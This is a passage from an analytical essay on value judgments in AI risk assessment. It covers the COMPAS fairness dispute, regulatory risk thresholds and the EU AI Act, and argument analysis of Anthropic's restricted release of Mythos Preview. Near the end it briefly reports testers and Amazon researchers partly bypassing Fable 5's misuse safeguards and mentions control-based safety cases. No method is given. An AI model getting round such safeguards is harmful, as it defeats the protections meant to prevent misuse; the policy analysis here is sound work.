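Suppose two regulators read the same evidence, accept an expert estimate that *p* is 2%, and make no arithmetic errors. One thinks failing to act would be 20 times as bad as acting needlessly, so *L* = 20*C*. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%, and this regulator waits. The other thinks failing to act would be 100 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 1/101, or 1.0%, so this regulator acts.

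They would agree if the estimate were 0.5% or 10%, because their values change the verdict only when *p* lies between 1.0% and 4.8%. Whether a value choice matters therefore depends on the case. Sometimes the factual dispute is larger. For example, the forecasting tournaments and the Delphi study produced very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Even allowing for the studies' different definitions of catastrophe, people may disagree about what to do simply because they trust different groups of forecasters.

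Part of *L* is also factual, because it depends on how many people an attack would hurt. Values enter when someone weighs those injuries against the cost of the safeguard, for example by deciding whether harm to foreigners or later generations counts in full. The formula also assumes that people should minimise the average cost. Someone who thinks society should pay extra to avoid ruinous losses would reject that assumption.

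Companies already make value judgments when they assess AI risk. When OpenAI treats a model as having reached a capability threshold because it cannot rule this out, it prefers the risk of needless safeguards to the risk of missing the danger. This choice reflects a judgment about which error is worse, not a finding that the model has reached the threshold.

Scientists often follow a convention instead of weighing the consequences of error in each case. Many reject the hypothesis of "no effect" only if results at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time without any effect. The convention keeps false alarms rare, but when data are scarce it also makes real effects easy to miss. Suppose a company tests whether a model helps 20 novices with a dangerous laboratory task and finds no statistically significant effect. If the company then treats the model as safe, it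 has given a missed danger less weight than a false alarm, perhaps without anyone noticing the choice.

### The dispute over fair risk scores

Values can also enter through the words that describe a finding. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed to words such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at once. A historian who calls a king cruel reports what the king did and also condemns it. Putnam argued that nobody could tell which acts count as cruel without some grasp of why people condemn cruelty. The vocabulary of AI risk contains many such words, including "harm", "safe" and "fair".

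In 2016 a public dispute arose in the United States over the meaning of "fair". Northpointe sold courts a program called COMPAS, which scored defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the software was biased against Black people. The reporters had obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records.

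The reporters also had to make choices. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. On these definitions the software was right about as often for white defendants (59%) as for Black defendants (63%), but its mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones as likely to do so. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones as low risk.

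Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for everyone, because the Black and white defendants whom the software flagged reoffended at similar rates, a property statisticians call predictive parity. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, the company declined to share its calculations, saying they were proprietary. Outsiders could still check the claim against the public data, and the data supported it. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Combined with ProPublica's error rates, these figures imply that about 62% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

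Both sides had therefore described the software correctly, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why. The proof uses four quantities for each group. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged.

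In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the software flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The following invented groups of 1,200 people both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35.

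| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 390 | 234 |
| Others flagged wrongly | 260 | 156 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 19% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the software flags go on to reoffend, and the software misses 35% of those who reoffend. Yet among people who would not have reoffended, members of group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as members of group B.

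The designers could remove this difference, but only by creating another. If they flagged fewer people in group A until its false-positive rate fell to 19%, and a flag remained 60% reliable, the software would miss 72% of that group's reoffenders. Chouldechova found a similar figure, about 70%, for Black defendants in the real data. The designers could instead set different cutoffs for the two groups, which Chouldechova thinks may be better in some cases, but "high risk" would then mean something different for Black defendants than for white defendants. More data could not remove the conflict, which disappears only if the base rates are equal or the software never raises a false alarm.

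People who want equal false-positive rates can argue that someone who will not reoffend should not face a greater chance of detention because of their group. Those who want predictive parity can argue that a judge should be able to interpret a score without first asking about the defendant's race. Both arguments concern how courts ought to treat people, and Chouldechova accordingly calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

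The cutoff also raised the problem of inductive risk. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as flagging someone wrongly, or more. Putting these ratios into the rule *C*/(*C* + *L*) gives thresholds of 28% and 6%. The average defendant of either race in Broward County had a risk of reoffending above both, so a court that took the ratios literally would treat nearly everyone as high risk. Few people would accept that result, and some would reject the ratios because of it.

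Part of the dispute was empirical, because the data recorded arrests and the question was who had committed crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in one year's official figures. If the police were more likely to catch offenders of one race than of another, the measured base rates were misleading, and so were any error rates calculated from them. Better evidence on this could have changed the size of the conflict, but it could have ended the conflict only by showing that the true base rates were equal.

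The COMPAS case supports Putnam only in part. Statisticians separated the description from the evaluation by replacing "fair" with several exact properties that anyone could check. Both sides could then agree that the software had predictive parity and unequal error rates. This made the value question much clearer but didn't answer it, because no calculation could show which property a court should demand.

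"Safe" may be harder to break down this way. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, note that people apply the word to a system's design, its operating conditions, and its users' experience. They argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve this vagueness and that the people a system affects need ways to influence the criteria. The COMPAS case suggests that formalism is still a good way to find out what those people disagree about.

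### How much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect estimate, in terms that everyone accepts, would not determine how much risk to allow. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) studied how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries set risk thresholds, to see what AI regulators could learn. They found that setting a threshold requires three normative trade-offs, which depend on judgments about what ought to happen.

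The most difficult value judgment is how to weigh harms against benefits. Shipping regulators tried to do this systematically by calculating how much benefit aviation produces per life lost, using company revenues to measure the benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. The method would work badly for AI, because companies' revenues may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. It is also unclear whether a scientific discovery can make up for discrimination or disinformation, particularly when the people harmed are not the ones who benefit.

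Regulators also have to decide how much weight to give the cost of reducing a risk. Many use two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. They must therefore spend more on safety than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify, but the rule does not specify how much more.

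The remaining trade-off, over uncertainty, is the problem of inductive risk again. A regulator who worries more about missing a danger will set a stricter threshold to allow for errors in the estimates. Koessler and colleagues think this safety margin should be larger for harms that are serious or irreversible. Some regulators are also more cautious about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would justify. Dutch nuclear rules limit the probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year, one that kills 100 people to 1 in 10 million, and one that kills 1,000 people to 1 in a billion. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely, whereas ten times less likely would be enough if the regulator gave every death the same weight.

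Choices about scope can matter as much. A threshold that covers only harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it may omit a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A rule limited to a model's direct effects would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure only the risk that AI adds, but they point out that someone must first choose the baseline. If each company compares its model with a world in which its competitors have already released theirs, every model may appear to add little risk.

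Regulators have made these choices very differently. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges across industries and countries from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. British rules on the transport of dangerous substances would accept a probability of 1 in 10 million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat even 1 in a billion as unacceptable. Some of the difference may reflect how useful each activity is or how cheaply its operators can make it safer, so the figures do not measure differences in values alone. They do show that one regulator can accept a probability that another rejects.

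Koessler and colleagues still see a use for risk thresholds. A company that states how much risk it will accept before it sees the estimate cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose their capability thresholds until the estimates become more reliable. They also argue that companies already make the trade-offs implicitly whenever they decide to release a model.

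### What the EU AI Act leaves open

Koessler and colleagues deal mainly with deaths and economic losses, which can be measured in units, but the EU's AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights. Orwat and colleagues examined what this aim requires of those who apply the Act. They call it "normative ambiguity" when the people assessing a risk disagree about which values, concepts and priorities are legitimate, leaving no clear criterion for judging the risk.

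Computer scientists measure privacy with tools such as *k*-anonymity, which requires that each person's record look the same as those of at least *k* − 1 other people. This treats privacy as not being identifiable. German constitutional law recognises a broader right, informational self-determination, which also protects people's freedom to develop and express themselves without worrying about how others will use their data. Face recognition cameras could discourage people from joining a demonstration even if the operator kept every record secure. An assessor who used only *k*-anonymity would miss that harm.

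The Act provides for metrics and thresholds but mostly leaves others to choose them. Orwat and colleagues give the example of deciding which kind of error to reduce. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, while criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person. A single standard for all sectors could therefore be wrong in most of them. Using a fairness metric also presupposes that scoring people is legitimate. A Finnish tribunal questioned that legitimacy in a case about automated credit decisions, objecting to judging one person's creditworthiness by statistics about other people.

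Several bodies make the choices. The European Commission assigns types of AI system to risk categories, but in some cases a company may judge that its system poses no significant risk and so avoid the stricter rules. Most companies that fall under those rules check their own compliance. They must decide which risks they can "reasonably" reduce and how much remaining risk is "acceptable". The law presumes that they comply if they follow official technical standards, which private standards organisations write. The Commission's impact assessment warned that technical standards might not fully respect existing EU law on data protection and discrimination.

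Orwat and colleagues contrast this with environmental and workplace safety rules, where scientists can often measure the dose at which a substance begins to do harm. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because some substances are harmful at any dose. For these, scientists can measure how many people will fall ill at each level of exposure, but a regulator still has to decide how many are too many. Rights do pose an additional difficulty, because many lawyers hold that nobody may trade human dignity against other goods. On that view, a scale from slight to serious violations misrepresents what the right means.

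Orwat and colleagues object to a single interpretation of fairness across all sectors, yet they regret that legislators did not define acceptable levels of risk centrally. To satisfy both demands, legislators would have to set a separate level for each use, such as credit scoring, medical diagnosis and policing. That would take much more work than the Act's general framework, and they would have to update the levels as the technology changed.

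### Can experts leave the values to others?

Defenders of value-free expertise can reply to Rudner, as Jeffrey (1956) did in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the people who have to act to weigh the consequences. This also helps when one finding affects many decisions. A doctor treating children and a vet treating dogs may need different levels of confidence that a vaccine contains no live virus, so a scientist who simply declared it safe would be making the decision for both of them.

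Jeffrey's reply works well against the simplest form of the argument. In the safeguard example, the experts needed only to report that *p* was 2%, and each regulator could do the rest. SaferAI's method likewise produces a range of possible damage and leaves others to decide how much is too much. A court could also ask for a defendant's estimated probability of reoffending instead of a label such as "high risk".

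Rudner had anticipated the reply, and he answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%. Jeffrey denied this, since holding a belief to a certain degree does not mean accepting a further claim about that belief. He seems right about a single scientist's private opinion, but publishing an estimate also requires a decision. SaferAI's researchers, for example, had to decide whether the answers of their simulated experts were good enough to publish, and a mistake either way could have had consequences. They published the answers with a warning, which was reasonable but still a decision about which error to risk.

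Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele relies partly on the format in which advisers have to communicate their results, and partly on the difference between private and public decisions. A scientist can privately hold a vague or shifting opinion, but an adviser has to give a minister a particular statement. If the minister's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", the adviser must decide whether to round a doubtful case up or down. This is a modest case of inductive risk, and a more detailed form would reduce it.

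Jeffrey's reply also doesn't cover definitions. Before an expert can report the probability of a catastrophe, somebody must decide whether a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as in California's law on frontier AI, or more than a million deaths, as in the Delphi study. An expert could avoid that choice by reporting a probability for every possible number of deaths, but this would still leave the choice to count deaths and not lost jobs or lost privacy.

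In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), the philosopher Gregor Betz argued that scientists can, and should, qualify their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. A scientist who cannot be confident that a model will help attackers can say that it may, give a wide range, or list the conditions under which the result would hold. Once the risk of error is negligible, its consequences hardly matter. The AI Security Institute followed much the same policy when it reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack but added that the network had no active defenders. Readers still learned something important from the qualified result.

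Hedging works less well when someone has to decide soon. If experts say only that *p* lies between 0.5% and 10%, their claim may be beyond reasonable doubt, but it helps neither regulator, because both thresholds lie inside the range. A narrower range would be more useful and more likely to be wrong. Betz can answer that scientists have no duty to be useful if that means making unsupported claims. But a regulator who gets no usable advice will normally leave things as they are, which amounts to waiting. Experts who hedge to stay neutral should at least point out when delay does harm.

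The strongest reply is to put the values into the model openly and let people vary them. An analyst can rearrange the rule for acting so that it shows the point at which the decision changes:

act if *L*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

At *p* = 2% the right-hand side is 49. The analyst can then tell the regulators to require the safeguard if they think a missed danger is more than 49 times as bad as a needless precaution. The analyst does not need an opinion on that ratio. For police face recognition, the corresponding figure would be the number of extra useful leads the lower setting yields for each extra wrong match, calculated separately for each group of people the software might misidentify.

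Testing how sensitive the result is to each choice also helps separate factual disputes from disputes about values. Suppose the experts know only that *p* lies between 1% and 4%. The critical ratio is then 99 at the low end and 24 at the high end. Throughout that range, the regulator who puts the ratio at 20 would wait and the one who puts it at 100 would act. Research that narrowed the range would change neither decision, so the regulators would do better to discuss why their ratios differ. If both had put the ratio at 50, the research would have been worth funding because it could have changed their decision.

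This method answers most of the objection from inductive risk, and analysts could use it far more than they do. It works for choices that someone has noticed and can express as a number or a short list of options. For example, the analyst can calculate a result with every borderline tumour slide counted as a tumour and again with none. But ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of an estimate, and the analyst must decide which of them to show to a busy official. The method also cannot represent a right that people refuse to trade, since any finite weight would imply that a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Once someone else has decided what counts as a violation, the analyst can only rule out the options that violate the right and compare the others.

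### What follows for expert authority

Once experts have separated out the value choices as far as they can, the conclusion about their authority is more modest and harder to dispute. Their expertise gives them no special standing to make those choices. A toxicologist knows far more than a factory's neighbours about how many cancers a chemical will cause, but not about how many cancers a cheaper product is worth. Likewise, being able to estimate how much an AI model would help criminals gives someone no special standing to say how much of that harm its benefits would justify.

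The argument still allows experts to make some value choices, since pathologists cannot consult the public about every doubtful slide. Douglas accepted that scientists have to make many such judgments themselves, and in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) she proposed a limit on how they do it. Values may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not count as a reason to believe the claim. For example, a scientist may demand stronger evidence before calling a chemical safe if an error would be deadly, but may not call it dangerous because she would welcome a ban. It is difficult for outsiders to enforce this limit, because the two motives can lead to the same published sentence. The limit therefore works best when scientists publish the standard of evidence they used.

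Experts can also get authority from delegation rather than skill, as when a legislature asks an agency to set a limit but can still overrule it. The terms of such delegation are in dispute. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the US Supreme Court has recently moved power from expert agencies to courts, Congress and the president because outsiders found the agencies' decisions too hard to understand and oversee. Caputo thinks the Court is right about the problem but is weakening the government's ability to deal with risks such as advanced AI. Whether value choices exist is a separate question from who should make them and how. Legislators could make some of them without learning how to estimate a probability. For instance, they could state how much worse they consider a missed danger than a needless precaution. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on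 frontier AI does this.

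## Analysing a policy as an argument

Legislators could express their view of the two kinds of error as a number, but no number can settle who should get a dangerous tool first or who is entitled to decide. Argumentative analysts address these questions by writing out the full argument for a policy, including the steps its supporters left unstated, and asking what would justify each one.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 suits the method because the company published its reasons and outsiders later checked much of the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious ones. The company expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. It therefore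 gave the model only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

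### Toulmin's six parts

The usual tool for breaking an argument into parts is the model that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought that formal logic poorly described how people argue in court or in science, and he divided an argument into six parts. The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, and the data are the facts that support it. The warrant is a general rule that allows the step from the data to the claim, and the backing is the reason for trusting that rule. The qualifier, often a word such as "probably", marks how firmly the speaker holds the claim. The rebuttal is the set of circumstances in which the rule would not apply.

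Anthropic did not set out its reasons in this form, but an analyst could reconstruct them like this:

| Part | Anthropic's case for restricting the model |
|---|---|
| Claim | Only selected organisations should use Mythos Preview. |
| Data | The model has found thousands of serious flaws and can exploit many of them. |
| Warrant | If a tool would help attackers and defenders alike, and nobody can yet block its misuse, defenders should have it first. |
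| Backing | Security researchers already keep a new flaw quiet for a while so that others can repair it. |
| Qualifier | For now. |
| Rebuttal | Unless attackers can get an equally good tool elsewhere, defenders cannot use the extra time, or good safeguards become available. |

Anthropic stated the claim and the data but left the warrant implicit, and the backing is the analyst's suggestion. The suggestion is reasonable because Anthropic follows the same convention when it reports flaws. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company explains that researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix is available. But the convention covers one flaw at a time and has a deadline, whereas Anthropic withheld a general ability for an unstated period.

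Separating the parts makes it easier to see what kind of reply would answer an objection. Test results could answer a critic who doubts the data, but a critic who rejects the warrant could accept every result and still object, perhaps because equal access would be fairer. The rebuttal is the most useful part for a policymaker because it specifies which events should end the policy even if nobody's values change.

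### Majone's analyst

In Majone's account, a policy analyst examines the evidence from several points of view, builds arguments for or against a policy, and presents them in a way meant to convince a particular audience. This takes technical competence as well as skill in rhetoric and in dialectic, which is the testing of a position through objections and replies.

Majone distinguished information from evidence. Information becomes evidence when someone selects it and uses it at a certain point in an argument to persuade certain people. For example, Anthropic reported in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. The figure is good evidence that the partners were using the model, but weak evidence that the world's software had become safer, because that depends on how many flaws people repaired. Hoppe (1999) notes in *Policy analysis, science and politics*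 that even Donald Campbell, a psychologist who championed testing policies by experiment, conceded that an experiment is in itself "no more than an argument" when its results remain open to conflicting interpretations.

Different audiences would have raised different objections to Anthropic's policy. A bank's head of security would ask whether the flaws in the bank's systems would be repaired in time. A volunteer who maintains open-source software would ask who would do the repairs, and a foreign government might ask why American companies came first. Anthropic's April announcement addressed the first concern fairly fully and the second partly, through donations, but did little to address the third. An analyst following Majone's advice would try to answer all three before the announcement, and would treat an unanswerable objection as a reason to change the policy as well as its presentation.

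Majone also defended the arguments officials make after a decision, which cynics dismiss as rationalisation. Other people can criticise, carry out or improve a policy only if they know what is supposed to justify it, and the justification may have to change as circumstances do. Anthropic's posts of May and June 2026 are arguments of this kind.

### Fischer's four levels

Toulmin's scheme does not tell an analyst which questions to ask. Fischer proposed four levels of them in his book *Evaluating Public Policy* (1995):

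1. **Verification.** Does the programme achieve its stated objectives, and does it do so better than the alternatives?
2. **Validation.** Are those objectives the right ones for this situation?
3. **Vindication.** Does pursuing them benefit society as a whole, and are the benefits and costs fairly shared?
4. **Social choice.** Can people defend the basic values on which that judgment rests?

In Toulmin's terms, an analyst tests the data at the first level, asks at the second whether the warrant applies to the case, and examines the backing at the third and fourth. Measurement matters most at the first level, but facts are relevant at every level.

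### Did the programme work?

Some of Anthropic's partners got results quickly. Anthropic reported that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Repairs to open-source software were slower. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company explained that many of the reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes make repairs without announcing them. It also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

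The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reported 37,966 findings from Anthropic, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These figures are less damning than they look. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, because people have to check each one first, and maintainers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The count also covers only open-source software, so it leaves out whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Even the open-source count may be too low. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's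 dashboard showed 421 repairs when its detailed ledger listed 202. Still, 217 repairs out of 7,349 published findings is only 3%.

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also compared how severely Anthropic's model and the maintainers rated the same flaws. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Counting serious flaws by the model's ratings will therefore overstate their number.

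Verification also requires a comparison with other ways of reaching the goal. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reports that 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better than earlier models. That is compatible with Garrity's figures, since a model can improve on its predecessors and still exaggerate.

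The effect of withholding the model from everyone else is much harder to verify, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some people in the security industry thought the response was overblown. A month without a major attack is weak evidence for that view, however, because the public does not have the model. Sceptics had a better comparison in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored similarly on many tests and had caused no disaster. Epoch AI replied that the scores were similar partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on others. On newer tests, the version that the partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, compared with two or three months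 for GPT-5.5. The seven-month estimate has a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, but even the low end supports some caution.

### Did the goal fit the situation?

Anthropic had withheld the model from the public and used it to search for flaws. The evidence supports the first policy better than the second. Epoch AI found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which is a reason to keep the model from attackers, but no clear jump in the ability to discover them. If older models were already good at discovery, defenders were mainly short of people to check and repair what the models found.

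Hoppe distinguishes first-order errors, in which an analyst picks the wrong causal explanation, from second-order errors, in which the analyst works on the wrong problem. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic planned to shift its help gradually from finding flaws to disclosing and repairing them. An evaluator who looked only for first-order errors and counted discoveries could have called the programme a success while it made a second-order error.

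The error was only partial, because the search worked well where the same organisation could find and repair a flaw. Anthropic says that business customers repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using one of its public models, largely because they were working on their own code. The goal suited Mozilla and Microsoft much better than a project run by a few volunteers.

Another question at this level is how long a head start lasts. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In late June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in models anyone can download had made the debate irrelevant. This is a strong argument against restricting a model indefinitely, but a weaker one against restricting it for a few months, since defenders have more reason to hurry if attackers will soon have the same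 tools.

Under the reconstructed rebuttal, the restriction also depended on a lack of safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. External testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way round the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one.

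The company may simply have finished its tests that week, since they had been going on for some time. But its standard also seems to have changed. Anthropic recalled promising to wait for safeguards that would "reliably prevent misuse". Its stated aim for Fable 5 was to make any remaining bypass so slow and costly that the company could detect and stop it before people used it at scale. The second standard may well be more realistic, but it is looser. The release would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had said in April how much resistance would be enough.

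### Did the goal serve the wider society?

Almost everyone benefits from safer software, so the third level is mainly about how the benefits and burdens were shared. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), described the programme as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". That description was too narrow, because about 40 other organisations also had access, but large American companies dominated the named partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

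Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is easy to defend, because a small hospital without access still benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs software it uses. But the hospital gets no help with programs that only it uses. Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, it had admitted about 200 organisations.

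Some of the burdens fell on people who had not agreed to them. Open-source maintainers received a stream of reports, many about software they maintain unpaid. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a precaution against other people's misuse also restricted researchers with harmless questions. Some of those who had to wait did not mind. Simon Willison, a software developer without access to Mythos Preview, thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

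An analyst would also ask who should choose the beneficiaries. Anthropic chose them, though it suggested in April that an independent body might be ideal for such work in the medium term. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved users. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) observed that the government still had no settled role in deciding on releases. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to which security teams could apply. This gave outsiders a clearer way to seek access, but the company still decided who received it.

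### Which basic values?

Anthropic's April announcement also contained a political premise. The company argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and that protecting critical infrastructure is a priority for democratic countries. An analyst at the fourth level asks whether such a premise could withstand criticism from people who do not share it.

One test is to reverse the roles. Suppose a Chinese developer gave a similar model only to Chinese companies and their friends abroad, arguing that China must stay ahead. Most Americans would not accept that reason. Anthropic's supporters would have to argue that democratic government makes the difference, for instance because voters and courts can restrain how democracies use the model. That reply has some force, but it commits them to caring about how decisions are made at home. Anthropic's own position is fairly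 consistent with that. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases and asked for a transparent statutory process. The same standard would apply to a company that selects partners by its own criteria.

People can accept the same policy without agreeing on everything at this level. Someone who believes a company may choose its customers and someone who believes dangerous tools need public control could both accept a restriction lasting a few months, but they would disagree about an indefinite one.

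### Safety cases

AI developers already use safety cases, which are structured written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators in Britain must produce them, and so must operators of offshore oil and gas platforms. Regulators introduced the offshore requirement after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Their notation is heavily influenced by Toulmin's work.

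*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make about an advanced model. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops the inability argument for hacking, dividing the claim that a model lacks dangerous ability into claims that testers can check about particular attackers and targets. Anthropic could hardly have used that template for Mythos Preview, and for Fable 5 it relied on controls.

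A safety case usually stays on Fischer's first level. Its writers take the purpose of the system and the meaning of "safe enough" as given, then try to show that the system meets the standard. They go a little further where the law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, because they then have to justify not reducing it further. The writers of a safety case for Fable 5 would not normally have to ask whether volunteers should bear the cost of repairs.

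The order of 12 June followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic did not deny that the bypass existed, but argued that it was narrow, that much weaker models could do the same things, and that a standard this strict would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. More tests of the safeguards could not have resolved the dispute, because the parties had not agreed how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic later proposed scoring a bypass on the ability it adds beyond existing tools, the range of tasks it works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Someone still has to decide which score is too high. A developer could include the reasons for that choice in the safety case, where critics could dispute them along with the test results.

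### When two analysts disagree

Another analyst might reconstruct Anthropic's warrant differently, perhaps as "no company should release a model whose misuse it cannot prevent". The choice affects the verdict on the June release. If the purpose of delaying release was to give defenders a head start, Anthropic ended that head start early, since maintainers had repaired only a small share of the flaws it had reported. But if Anthropic was waiting for safeguards, the release was justified as long as the safeguards were good enough.

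Anthropic's documents partly support both reconstructions. In May, Anthropic said it had not released such models because safeguards were lacking, and that it had created the partner programme because of the defenders' advantage. This favours the second reconstruction of the decision to withhold the model, though an analyst who relied on the April announcement alone could reasonably have chosen the first.

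Hoppe considers this a general weakness of the approach. Some practitioners have described useful skills and good examples, but they have codified so little that others cannot easily repeat an analysis or detect its errors. Analysts could reduce the problem by publishing the sentences behind each part of a reconstruction and asking the people who made the policy to correct it. They could also check which conclusions hold under more than one reconstruction. Here, both reconstructions support the conclusion that Anthropic should have said in advance how good the safeguards had to be. Quantitative analysts have a similar difficulty, as the experts' wide disagreements in the ransomware study showed, but they can at least report how far apart the estimates are. Argumentative analysts have no comparable measure.

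### When rhetoric beats evidence

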